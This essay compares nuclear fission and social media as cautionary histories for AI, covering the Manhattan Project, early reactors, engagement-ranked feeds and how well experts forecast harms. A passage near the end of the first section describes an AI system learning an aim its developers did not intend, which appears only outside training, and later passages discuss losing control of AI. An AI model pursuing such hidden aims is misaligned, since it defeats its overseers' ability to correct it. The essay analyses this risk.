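# Nuclear Fission and Social Media as Cautionary Cases for AI

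## What the makers of fission and social media intended, and what followed

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones, which releases energy. Two chemists in Berlin discovered it at the end of 1938 while trying to find out what neutrons do to uranium. Less than seven years later, the United States used it to destroy two Japanese cities. Social media are online services where people publish to one another. They began around 2000 as a way to keep in touch with friends. The largest services now show each user whatever their software predicts that user will click on, share or watch.

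People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the histories of nuclear fission and social media as warnings. In the usual account, well-meaning people made something for one purpose and it ended up serving another. That is partly right about social media but, as far as the engineering goes, nearly backwards about nuclear power. A technology can also depart from its makers' intentions in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

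### How a chain reaction works

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, the physicists who first explained the effect, calculated that each split releases about 200 million electron volts, whereas burning one atom of carbon releases about four. Each split also releases two or three neutrons. If these split other nuclei, which release neutrons that split still more, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction.

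Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 it runs steadily, which is what a power station needs. Above 1 it grows, and a bomb needs it to grow very quickly. If every split led to two more, about eighty doublings would split roughly as many nuclei as a kilogram of uranium contains, in under a millionth of a second.

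A lump of natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Over 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which splits only when hit by a fast neutron and more often slows the neutron down or absorbs it. Uranium-235, a slightly lighter form, splits under neutrons of any speed but makes up only 0.7 percent of the metal. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 very readily, so to build a reactor, engineers spread natural uranium through a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons before the uranium-238 can capture them. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) explains that this method would not work for a bomb, because the heat of a slow-neutron reaction would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. A uranium bomb therefore needs fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235. The two forms are chemically identical and can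 be separated only by their tiny difference in mass. Separating them took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme.

Using plutonium avoids the need to separate uranium isotopes. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which splits as easily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from used reactor fuel with chemical processes. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore makes bomb material even if its owner does not want any. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the main fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. They are the standard example of dual use, in which the same knowledge, material or system serves both peaceful and harmful ends.

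### From Berlin to Nagasaki

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy. They sent the result to Meitner, a former colleague who had fled Nazi persecution to Sweden. Within weeks, she and her nephew Frisch worked out that the nucleus was splitting. The American Institute of Physics' chronology *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* calls the phenomenon "totally unanticipated". The Danish physicist Niels Bohr carried the news to New York in January 1939, and by March teams there and in Paris had measured enough spare neutrons to make a chain reaction possible.

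Physicists saw at once that fission might yield cheap energy or a terrible explosive, but most thought both were far off. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, found that nuclear physicists in 1939 expected any weapon to be built by the next generation.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, wanted about $35,000 worth of graphite and uranium for a chain reaction experiment at Columbia University. Neither the Army nor the Navy would pay, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which released $6,000.

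The push for a bomb came from Britain. Early in 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that about five kilograms of pure uranium-235 would explode with the force of several thousand tonnes of dynamite. The MAUD Committee, the British government's scientific committee on the question, delivered two reports in July 1941. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Outline History of Nuclear Energy*, the first judged a bomb feasible and recommended giving it high priority. The second found that a "uranium boiler" had considerable promise as a source of power but was not worth pursuing during the war.

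After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States took over the lead. The Army ran the programme from mid-1942 under General Leslie Groves. Factories in Tennessee separated uranium-235, reactors in Washington State made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. Los Alamos tested a plutonium device on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

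### Which came first, the reactor or the bomb

The bomb programme began before there was a nuclear energy industry or a working reactor, so the common summary "nuclear energy turned to weapons" is misleading. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile 1, from graphite bricks and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, Fermi hoped it would answer open questions about the design of full-size plutonium production reactors, which others were already arranging to build. On 2 December 1942 it ran for 28 minutes, reached a multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006 and produced about half a watt, too little to require a cooling system. Groves's progress reports in 1943 put the cost of the whole American programme at over a billion dollars, and the World Nuclear Association notes that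 none of the work concerned uses of nuclear energy other than weapons.

Electricity came nine years after the first pile, and much of it came out of military designs.

| Date | Reactor | What its builders wanted from it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Chicago Pile 1, United States | Design data for plutonium production |
| September 1944 | B Reactor, Hanford, United States | Plutonium for bombs |
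| December 1951 | Experimental Breeder Reactor I, United States | A test of making new fuel from uranium-238; also the first usable nuclear electricity |
| June 1954 | AM-1, Obninsk, Soviet Union | Electricity, from a modified plutonium-production design |
| August 1956 | Calder Hall, Britain | Plutonium for bombs first, electricity second |
| December 1957 | Shippingport, United States | Electricity, from a submarine reactor design |

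The 1951 entry amounted to four light bulbs, shown in a photograph in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's EBR-1 reactor spawned worldwide nuclear industry* (2011). Calder Hall is the more telling case. Britain had built two reactors at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, to make plutonium for its first bombs, and they vented their heat into the air. They produced enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year. Taylor (2016) writes in *August 27, 1956* that once the Korean War had begun, the military wanted enough for 200, so Britain needed a new reactor. That reactor, Calder Hall, became what Taylor calls the world's first true nuclear power station. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers also says its primary purpose was to produce weapons-grade plutonium.

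The common phrase is still partly right, because in some cases the idea of nuclear power came first. Ord observes that every country in the race began designing reactors before anyone there had thought of a plutonium bomb. Fermi and Szilard were experimenting with a water-filled device in April 1939, but physicists at Princeton and in Germany did not suggest until 1940 that a reactor would breed a new explosive element. In 1941 the MAUD scientists even thought that the Americans were concentrating on power and ship propulsion. So between 1940 and 1942 the bomb programme did absorb a half-formed plan for an energy machine, but that plan consisted of sketches and small experiments. The working technology that the programme produced was for weapons, and governments and companies later adapted it to make electricity. President Dwight Eisenhower gave that effort its slogan, "Atoms for Peace",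 in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953.

### From friend lists to ranked feeds

The history of social media is harder to date than that of fission. It has no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and the important changes were product updates. SixDegrees (1997), Friendster (2002) and MySpace (2003) let members list their friends and look at one another's pages. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook for his fellow Harvard students in February 2004, and it had a million users by the end of the year. To see what a friend had been doing, a user had to visit the friend's page.

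In September 2006 Facebook introduced the News Feed, which gathered friends' updates into a single stream. About three weeks later it opened registration to anyone with an email address. The feed at first put the newest items on top, according to Kim's undergraduate thesis on its history, *The Invisible Hand* (2024). Early Facebook and Twitter had no button for sharing someone else's post, so a post generally reached only the author's own contacts. Facebook added the like button in February 2009. That same year, with more than 300 million users, it replaced strict time order with a ranking based on what its software predicted each user would care about. Twitter made a similar change in 2016. On TikTok, which spread worldwide a few years later, the friend network hardly matters to what most people watch. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes the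 two decades as a shift from subscription, where people see posts from those they follow, to network, where they also see what those people share, to algorithm, where predicted interest determines what they see.

Advertising explains much of the direction social media took. Facebook charges its users nothing, and in the 2012 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, it reported that 85 percent of its 2011 revenue came from advertisers. Advertising revenue is roughly the number of users, times the minutes each one spends, times the adverts per minute, times the price of an advert. Showing more adverts per minute soon annoys users, but keeping them on the site longer annoys them much less. The company also learns about users' tastes from their likes and comments, and advertisers pay more to reach likely buyers.

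Engineers cannot tell whether showing one person a particular post first will raise revenue next year. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, this is why platforms came to rely on engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Platforms can measure engagement for every post within seconds. It is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that engineers set a system to maximise in place of what its makers or users want.

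Kim objects to explaining this by money alone. By 2009 a typical user had about 250 Facebook friends, most of them not close, and a chronological feed buried the few posts that mattered, so some kind of sorting had become unavoidable. The point is fair, and the Knight essay has a figure that supports it. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30 percent of the posts in their feeds in 2016. Kim also argues that Facebook cannot have acted solely for profit because it was already bringing in more cash than it spent in 2009. This argument is weaker, since companies that make money usually try to make more. And the number of posts explains why Facebook had to sort them, but not why it sorted them by engagement. It could have put close family first or let users set the order themselves.

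### Repurposing, side effect and drift

The study of such outcomes starts with "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton asked why deliberate acts so often have results that the actor did not expect, and listed five reasons. People may not know enough to foresee the results. They may err, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider the later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require an act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it predicted.

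Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, which are different from unintended ones. Hahn and Strassmann did not intend their discovery of fission to lead to a bomb, but Szilard had thought of one in 1933, five years earlier. Merton also warned that people's purposes are hard to establish because they tidy them up afterwards, like a rider who is thrown from his horse and declares that he was only dismounting. Companies' mission statements and physicists' memoirs are therefore equally suspect as evidence of what they intended.

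Many literary critics reject the idea that an author's intention settles what a text means, and call it the intentional fallacy. In *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, the philosopher of technology Don Ihde (2008) argued that the same mistake is common in accounts of technology, which assume that a designer shapes passive material to fit a purpose and the intended use follows. Ihde countered that the material's constraints and possibilities, and the culture into which a device arrives, also shape its use. He described technologies as "multistable", able to settle into several different uses. The British reactors fit this description well. Windscale discarded its heat as waste, while Calder Hall used it to generate electricity. The generals wanted plutonium from both, but it would have been a nuisance to a country that wanted only electricity.

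Ihde's argument shows that intentions do not determine outcomes, but it does not classify the ways the two can differ. Three terms are useful for this. Repurposing is the deliberate use of a technology for something its makers did not intend. A side effect is an unintended result of a technology doing what its makers built it to do. Drift is a gradual change in a technology's purpose under commercial or political pressure, without any single decision to change it.

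The results of nuclear fission diverged from what people intended in at least three ways. The first was deliberate repurposing, in which governments took a published finding and spent a fortune turning it into a weapon. The second was a change of target. Many of the scientists had joined to forestall a German bomb, but Germany had wound down its own weapon effort by 1942 and surrendered in May 1945, two months before Los Alamos tested the bomb in the desert, and the United States dropped its bombs on Japan. For those scientists, this is best described as drift, because the work continued after their original reason for it had lapsed. It is doubtful that anything had diverged for Groves, whose job was to deliver a weapon for the war his country was fighting. The third came after the war, when some countries accepted help with civil nuclear power or research and used it towards weapons, as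 India did for its 1974 test. This was repurposing by the recipients, and a side effect made it possible, because a reactor that works as its supplier promised also produces plutonium.

Social media also supply examples of all three kinds. The Myanmar military repurposed Facebook when its officers posed as fans of pop stars and national heroes to spread propaganda against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, as *The New York Times* reported in 2018. When YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, misleading and sexualised preview images spread across the site as a side effect, and in 2012 the company switched to ranking by predicted watching time. Facebook's larger change, from a student directory to a business that sells attention, looks like drift. Opening the site to everyone answered a demand, gathering updates in one place saved effort, and ranking dealt with the large number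 of posts, so keeping in touch could become secondary without anyone at Facebook deciding in any one year that it should.

The distinction affects which safeguards work. Controls on who may obtain a material or a system can limit repurposing but not side effects, because side effects reach the intended users. Testing before release can catch side effects but will usually miss drift, because the purpose has not yet changed.

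### Whose intentions count

All of these judgements depend on whose intentions count, and many people were involved. Hahn and Strassmann were identifying the chemical products of an experiment, not designing a device, and a definition of "designer" that includes them would include everyone who publishes a finding. Meitner and Frisch explained fission, but only Frisch worked on the bomb. He helped write the memorandum that led Britain to start work on one, and later went to Los Alamos. Meitner refused an invitation to join the British team there.

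Szilard has a better claim to be called a maker of fission, having thought of the chain reaction, worked with Fermi on the first pile and helped persuade the American government to act. But his intentions changed during the war, so any claim that the bomb escaped "what Szilard intended" has to specify the month. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, the official who had directed the early uranium research, to hurry, arguing that the public would never grasp the danger of atomic weapons unless someone used them in the present war. In June 1945 he signed a report warning of an arms race if the United States bombed Japan without first demonstrating the weapon on an uninhabited area.

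The Manhattan Project as a whole had a clear aim, but most of its contributors had no say in it. At its peak, by Ord's estimate, the project employed a thousandth of the American population. When the Army's engineers asked the Goodyear company for a giant square balloon to enclose Fermi's pile, security rules kept them from telling the company what it was for.

Intentions are divided more evenly on a social media platform, which makes it harder to assign blame. Engineers choose what the ranking software predicts, owners choose to fund the platform with advertising, and advertisers choose what to pay for. Users also play a part. Zuckerberg presented the opening of Facebook in 2006 as a response to "the requests of millions of people". The Knight essay argues that two familiar questions are badly posed: whether Twitter's users or its algorithm make the site so negative, and whether YouTube's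 viewers or its recommendations lead people to extremes. It attributes the effects to the interaction of software, users and the people who make posts and videos for a living, each adapting to the others, and says researchers lack the methods and access to untangle them fully. This is persuasive as a description of causes, but it explains less about responsibility, because the company can change the ranking for everyone overnight, while a user can only change a few habits or leave.

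A workable rule is to define the designers at each step as the people who could have chosen differently about how the technology would work or what it would be for, and to count only the intention they acted on at that step. This rule narrows the gap between intention and outcome on the path from Hahn's laboratory to Hiroshima. The people who decided to build a bomb succeeded, and most of those who had hoped for something else no longer had a say by then. Facebook's owners also largely got the business they were aiming for, whatever the students who joined in 2004 had expected.

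In both histories every intention, good or bad, belonged to a person or an organisation. A reactor has no aims, and a feed ranks posts by a target that engineers wrote and can inspect and change when the results disappoint them. An advanced AI system, however, could learn to pursue something its developers did not intend. Developers train such a system by adjusting its internal parameters until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. A system can score well in training despite having learned a different aim, and the difference may show only later, in circumstances the training never covered. This could happen without anyone repurposing the system, and without pressure from a market or a government changing its purpose. It would also differ from a side effect, which accompanies a machine doing its intended job, because the system would be doing a different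 job, perhaps very capably.

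## What was foreseen, by whom, and who was believed

Scientists and novelists discussed atomic explosives for decades before anyone had good evidence for them, and physicists took the idea seriously within weeks of getting some. This history doesn't fit well with either of the two popular accounts of fission and social media. In one, nobody could have foreseen the harm. In the other, experts foresaw it and the powerful ignored them, so governments should listen to the experts who now warn about AI. There is less evidence of what people foresaw about social media, and the best-known statements came after the products had spread.

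### Forty years of talk about atomic energy

The chemist Frederick Soddy studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford in Montreal and saw that atoms hold far more energy than any chemical reaction releases. In 1903 he called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only need a detonator. Badash and colleagues credit him with the first public warning of the danger. Rutherford joked that year about a wave of disintegration that would turn the planet into helium.

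Soddy's ideas reached a wide public through fiction. Wells acknowledged in *The World Set Free* (1914) that long passages of the novel came from Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium*. A May 1914 notice, republished by Scientific American as *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, also traced the fictional bomb to Soddy. In the story, scientists learn to release atomic energy, a war in 1956 destroys the world's great cities, and the survivors set up a world government. Wells's physics was much worse than his politics. His bombs worked by speeding up radioactive decay, and they went on exploding for days. Rutherford was right about decay when he told the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1914 that every attempt to change its rate had failed. He also said that the novel's scenario did not look promising.

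The argument went on through the 1920s. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that atomic energy would certainly come and that scientists must answer for its consequences. The Bishop of Ripon suggested in 1927, half in jest, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, replied that the creator had made the world foolproof. He also cited measurements of atomic masses, which showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up. These elements make up less than one percent of matter. Badash and colleagues point out that one percent of the Earth's crust is still a great deal, and that Millikan overlooked fusion, the joining of light atoms.

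In September 1933, Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "talking moonshine". Experimental results supported him. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. Even if each proton carried only 20,000 electron volts, the experiment would have used over a hundred thousand times more energy than it released.

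He was also less certain than the quotation suggests. Around 1930 he had quietly told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's defence committee, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a lecture in January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. But Bohr thought that month that practical atomic energy looked more remote the more physicists learned.

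Physicists repeatedly made the same bad argument for calm. In 1922, Rutherford assured a friend that if matter could disintegrate in this way, it would have done so long ago on a planet as old as Earth. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction to Frisch in 1939, he reasoned similarly that fission could not be releasing enough neutrons, because uranium ore still lay in the ground. The argument shows only that a chain reaction does not start easily in ordinary rock, which does not rule out engineers starting one with purified metal and graphite. In 1972, French scientists even found that natural chain reactions had run in uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, some two billion years ago.

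None of these forecasters, hopeful or sceptical, predicted fission. They had only seen nuclei lose small pieces, and their forecasts assumed better versions of processes they already knew. The German chemist Ida Noddack proposed in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large fragments, but, as Ord notes, she offered no proof and had little influence.

### Szilard's missing reaction

Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in Berlin in 1932 and thought of it only as fiction, he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), a posthumous memoir based on tapes. The following year, in London, a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech made him wonder whether Rutherford was wrong. While crossing a street, he realized that if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction.

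Szilard applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty, because that was the only way to keep it secret. As the historian Alex Wellerstein explained in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Szilard in effect claimed that a chain reaction would follow if some nuclear process took in one neutron and gave out more than one. He did not know of any such process. Nobody discovered fission until more than four years later, so Ord cannot be right to describe the patent as one on the idea of fission. The patent also relied on clusters of two or four neutrons that no one had observed, and some of the reactions in it would have released no energy.

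Wellerstein argues that the people who turned Szilard away weren't fools, because Szilard was asking them to assume a phenomenon that nobody knew existed and no experiment supported. He calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and suggests that a visionary may just be a crank who later turns out to be right.

Szilard's own search supports this. He first considered beryllium, which seemed unstable only because the published atomic mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to hire someone to test all 92 elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, which Weizmann tried but failed to raise. With the money, Szilard might have reached uranium, but he might well have failed to recognize fission. Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 and believed they were making new, heavier elements. It is also far from obvious that the world would have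 been safer if Szilard had succeeded and Hitler's government had learned about fission in 1935.

By the end of 1938 another candidate, indium, had failed. On 21 December Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. When he heard about fission in January, five years of mostly wrong ideas had prepared him to see at once that the fragments should give off neutrons. He cabled London to disregard his letter.

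### Two meanings of "conservative"

Szilard wanted to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from German physicists. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to talk to Fermi, who now worked there. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said the possibility was remote, and put it at ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it. The only source for this exchange is Szilard's recollection some two decades later.

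Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but meant opposite things by it. Fermi meant playing down a dramatic result until someone had shown it to be real, while Szilard meant assuming that the danger was real and taking precautions. Both habits are sensible, but Fermi's concerns how likely a chain reaction is, and Szilard's concerns whether to prepare for one. If precautions would prevent the loss from being unprepared, they are worth taking whenever that loss, multiplied by the probability of a chain reaction, is greater than the burden of taking them. At a probability of ten percent, the loss would have to be more than ten times the burden, so a person can think that a chain reaction probably won't work and still agree with Szilard. Ord reports the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it conservative to assume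 slow progress and safety researchers thought it conservative to assume fast progress.

An experiment soon narrowed the disagreement over p. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon that splitting uranium gives off fast neutrons. Fermi's team found the same with a different apparatus.

The story now circulates as a lesson about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, skips the discovery of fission between the street crossing in 1933 and Fermi's "Nuts!" Fermi was judging a phenomenon that physicists had known about for a few weeks. No one had yet measured whether it released neutrons, and he was already preparing to do so. The omission makes him appear to reject a finished idea on instinct. The essay's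 narrower lesson, that even a great expert's first reaction is poor evidence about a radical possibility, is sounder. The essay also explicitly rejects the idea that every remote danger deserves attention.

### How far the estimates moved

Physicists who accepted that a chain reaction was possible still had to work out whether anyone could build a bomb. Bohr told colleagues at Princeton in April 1939 that building one would take the entire efforts of a country. In Ord's version of the remark, the United States would have to become "one huge factory". The difficulty was separating uranium-235, and nobody yet knew how much of it a bomb needed.

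In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a physicist in Paris, published the first estimate of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. His figure was 44 tons, or 13 if a surrounding layer reflected escaping neutrons back in. Less than a year later Frisch and Peierls put the figure at "a pound or two", roughly fifty thousand times less than 44 tons. Most of the drop came because they calculated for nearly pure uranium-235 split by fast neutrons, while Perrin had calculated for ordinary uranium in the form of oxide. Ord mistakenly presents Perrin's figure as an estimate for uranium-235.

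| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | A pound or two of uranium-235 for a critical mass | The Hiroshima bomb held about 51 kg; less than half would have been enough |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | 10 kg per bomb, exploding like 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons of TNT |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | $20 million for a plant making ten bombs a year | At least $870 million for the American uranium plants |
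| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | $1.4 million in running costs per bomb | About $97 million |
| Late 1942 | Vannevar Bush | $400 million in all, with bombs from about the turn of 1945 | $2 billion, with the first bomb in July 1945 |

Frisch and Peierls's first estimate of the critical mass was too low by a factor of at least ten. The MAUD Committee underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40 and the cost of running it by a factor of about 70. Yet they were right about what mattered most, that a rich country could make a bomb during the war. Bohr understood the physics and the difficulty but wrongly concluded that a bomb would take the efforts of a whole country. The project was huge, but it never took anything close to that, though Bohr joked when he saw the factories that he had been right all along. The underestimates may even have helped the project. Badash and colleagues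 remark that history might have been different if anyone in 1939 had been able to predict the final cost.

Journalists both overstated and understated the danger. In May 1939 William Laurence of *The New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. A year later Harrington (1940) reassured readers of *Scientific American* in an article called "Don't Worry, It Can't Happen". Harrington relied on experiments in Paris, where the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team had put uranium oxide in ordinary water. The reaction died out because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Readers could easily conclude that no arrangement would sustain a reaction, though the experiments had ruled out only this one.

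### The calculation that had to be right

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and a small group of physicists were discussing a fusion bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, warned that an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea. The explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth, and the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. After further calculations, the group concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. Teller had used very pessimistic assumptions.

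Ord gives them credit for checking but thinks they did it under poor conditions. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem independently, and that a "red team" should have made the best case for stopping.

He supports this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the United States exploded a fusion bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos predicted a yield equal to 5 million tons of TNT, and the bomb produced three times that. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would not contribute to the explosion. But fast neutrons broke it apart and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fed the fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

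The comparison is inexact because the Castle Bravo physicists needed a best estimate of the yield, whereas in 1942 they only had to show that a reaction would fall short of sustaining itself, and such a calculation can leave room for error. But a margin only protects against errors in the factors someone thought to include. The designers at Los Alamos left out a whole reaction, even though they knew more about fusion in 1954 than anyone did in 1942. Ord argues that with everyone's life at stake, the chance of a serious mistake should have been below one percent, but it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that it was.

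### What social media insiders said, and when

Some warnings about personalised media came early. In *Republic.com* (2001), published three years before Facebook existed, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who could filter their own news would hear mostly from those who agreed with them, and that this would make them more extreme. He was thinking mainly of choices that readers would make themselves. Eli Pariser's *The Filter Bubble* (2011) warned instead about software that chooses for them. By then Facebook had been ranking its feed for about two years.

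The most quoted statements come from insiders. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said at an Axios event in November 2017 that the founders had set out to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible. He said that likes and comments gave users a small reward that kept them posting, which exploited a weakness in human psychology, and that he, Zuckerberg and others had understood this and done it anyway.

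Parker's words are not proof of foresight, because he spoke them twelve years after stepping down as president, and Facebook did not add its like button until 2009. Merton's warning that people tidy up their accounts of their purposes afterwards applies to confessions as well as excuses. Parker also said in the same remarks that he was not sure he had understood the consequences of a network with a billion or more users. If both of his statements are accurate, the founders knew they were making Facebook habit-forming but did not know how it would affect society.

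Chris Wetherell, who led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009, told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that he had expected the button to help people whom the media overlooked. When he later watched a Twitter mob use it, he thought his team might have handed a four-year-old a loaded weapon. His account is good evidence that the button made pile-ons easier, but not that anyone had predicted them.

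Only one of the well-known insider statements dates from before the public argument over social media took off. In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, wrote in an internal memo that connecting people might lead to a death through bullying or help terrorists coordinate an attack, and that the company connected people anyway. BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018. Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and had not agreed with it even at the time, and Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. Still, the memo shows that a senior executive could name serious harms in writing while the company was growing fast. Those harms came from bullies and terrorists repurposing the platform, and he did not mention the side effects of ranking posts for engagement, which Facebook's own researchers later studied.

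The founders of social media knew something about how their products held attention, but the larger social effects mostly became an issue once the products were in use. Nobody had a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's predicting these effects.

### From past warnings to AI

The argument that people build on these histories usually goes by quickly. Written out, it needs five claims:

1. Experts foresaw the harms of earlier technologies.
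2. They had good reasons for what they said.
3. People at the time could have told them apart from experts who were wrong.
4. Those who now warn about AI are in a similar position.
5. Acting on their warnings would make things better.

Experts did foresee the harm from fission, though Soddy and Wells foresaw a weapon without knowing how it could work. That is only partly true of social media. A stricter test is whether people had good reasons for their predictions. Szilard had them in March 1939 but not in 1934, when he was worried about the same thing. The Bishop of Ripon's proposed pause in research would, on simple arithmetic, have delayed the discovery of fission until 1948, but he had never heard of fission and was partly joking.

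The argument is weakest on telling good prophets from bad ones, because people tend to remember the ones who were right. Suppose that five of 100 new technologies prove disastrous, and that people had warned about all five and about 45 of the 95 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the disasters will find an ignored prophet every time, but someone who hears a new warning should put the chance of disaster at 5 in 50, or ten percent. These numbers are invented, but early nuclear history does include many failed prophecies, from radium-powered cars to an accidental explosion of the whole planet, as well as successful ones. Selective memory also makes sceptics look worse than they were. People quote Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" because he turned out to be wrong, and they tend to forget the dismissals that were right.

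This objection refutes the claim that AI's critics must be right because Szilard was. It does not justify ignoring them, since Rabi refused to call a ten percent chance remote. Critics should be judged by their evidence rather than by who they are.

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed the statement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think that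 people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, found that experts' views on losing control of AI ranged from implausible to likely. Its second edition, in February 2026, still described wide disagreement.

Whether today's AI critics resemble Szilard in 1934 or in 1939 depends on which of their claims is being considered. Capable AI systems and the methods for training them already exist, so the critics have much more to go on than Szilard did in 1934, when he patented a reaction no one had yet found. They still have to show that such systems will come to pursue aims of their own strongly and competently enough that people cannot correct them. In 1939 an experiment with a gram of radium settled the most urgent question in an afternoon. A test of an AI system is harder to interpret because it may not reveal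 a wrongly learned aim.

Even a correct warning may not lead to a good response. Szilard foresaw a dangerous reaction and tried to find it, then tried to keep it secret, and then urged the American government to investigate it. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists saw the main issues clearly and worked hard to improve matters, but did not obviously make the world better overall. Wellerstein thinks the 1934 patent achieved very little except to keep Szilard interested, so that he was ready when fission was discovered. People can be ready in this way without knowing in advance whose predictions are right. Those who fear AI and those who don't could each state now which findings would change their minds, and governments could decide now how they would respond to such findings.

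## Withholding dangerous results in 1939 and 1940

In 1935, years before anyone knew how to start a chain reaction, Szilard proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to think this premature until it was too late. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and partly because they disliked secrecy in science on principle.

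Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened once fission made the plan urgent. Physicists tried twice to keep their results from Germany, failing in the spring of 1939 and largely succeeding in 1940. It is hard to say how much difference their success made.

### The cable that never came

Szilard was visiting Princeton when he heard about fission in January 1939. He wanted to speak at once to Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the people most likely to think of a chain reaction, but he fell ill and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. According to his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi had already raised the idea at a private meeting in Washington by the time Szilard recovered. The delay probably changed little, since by Ord's account Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction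 within about a week.

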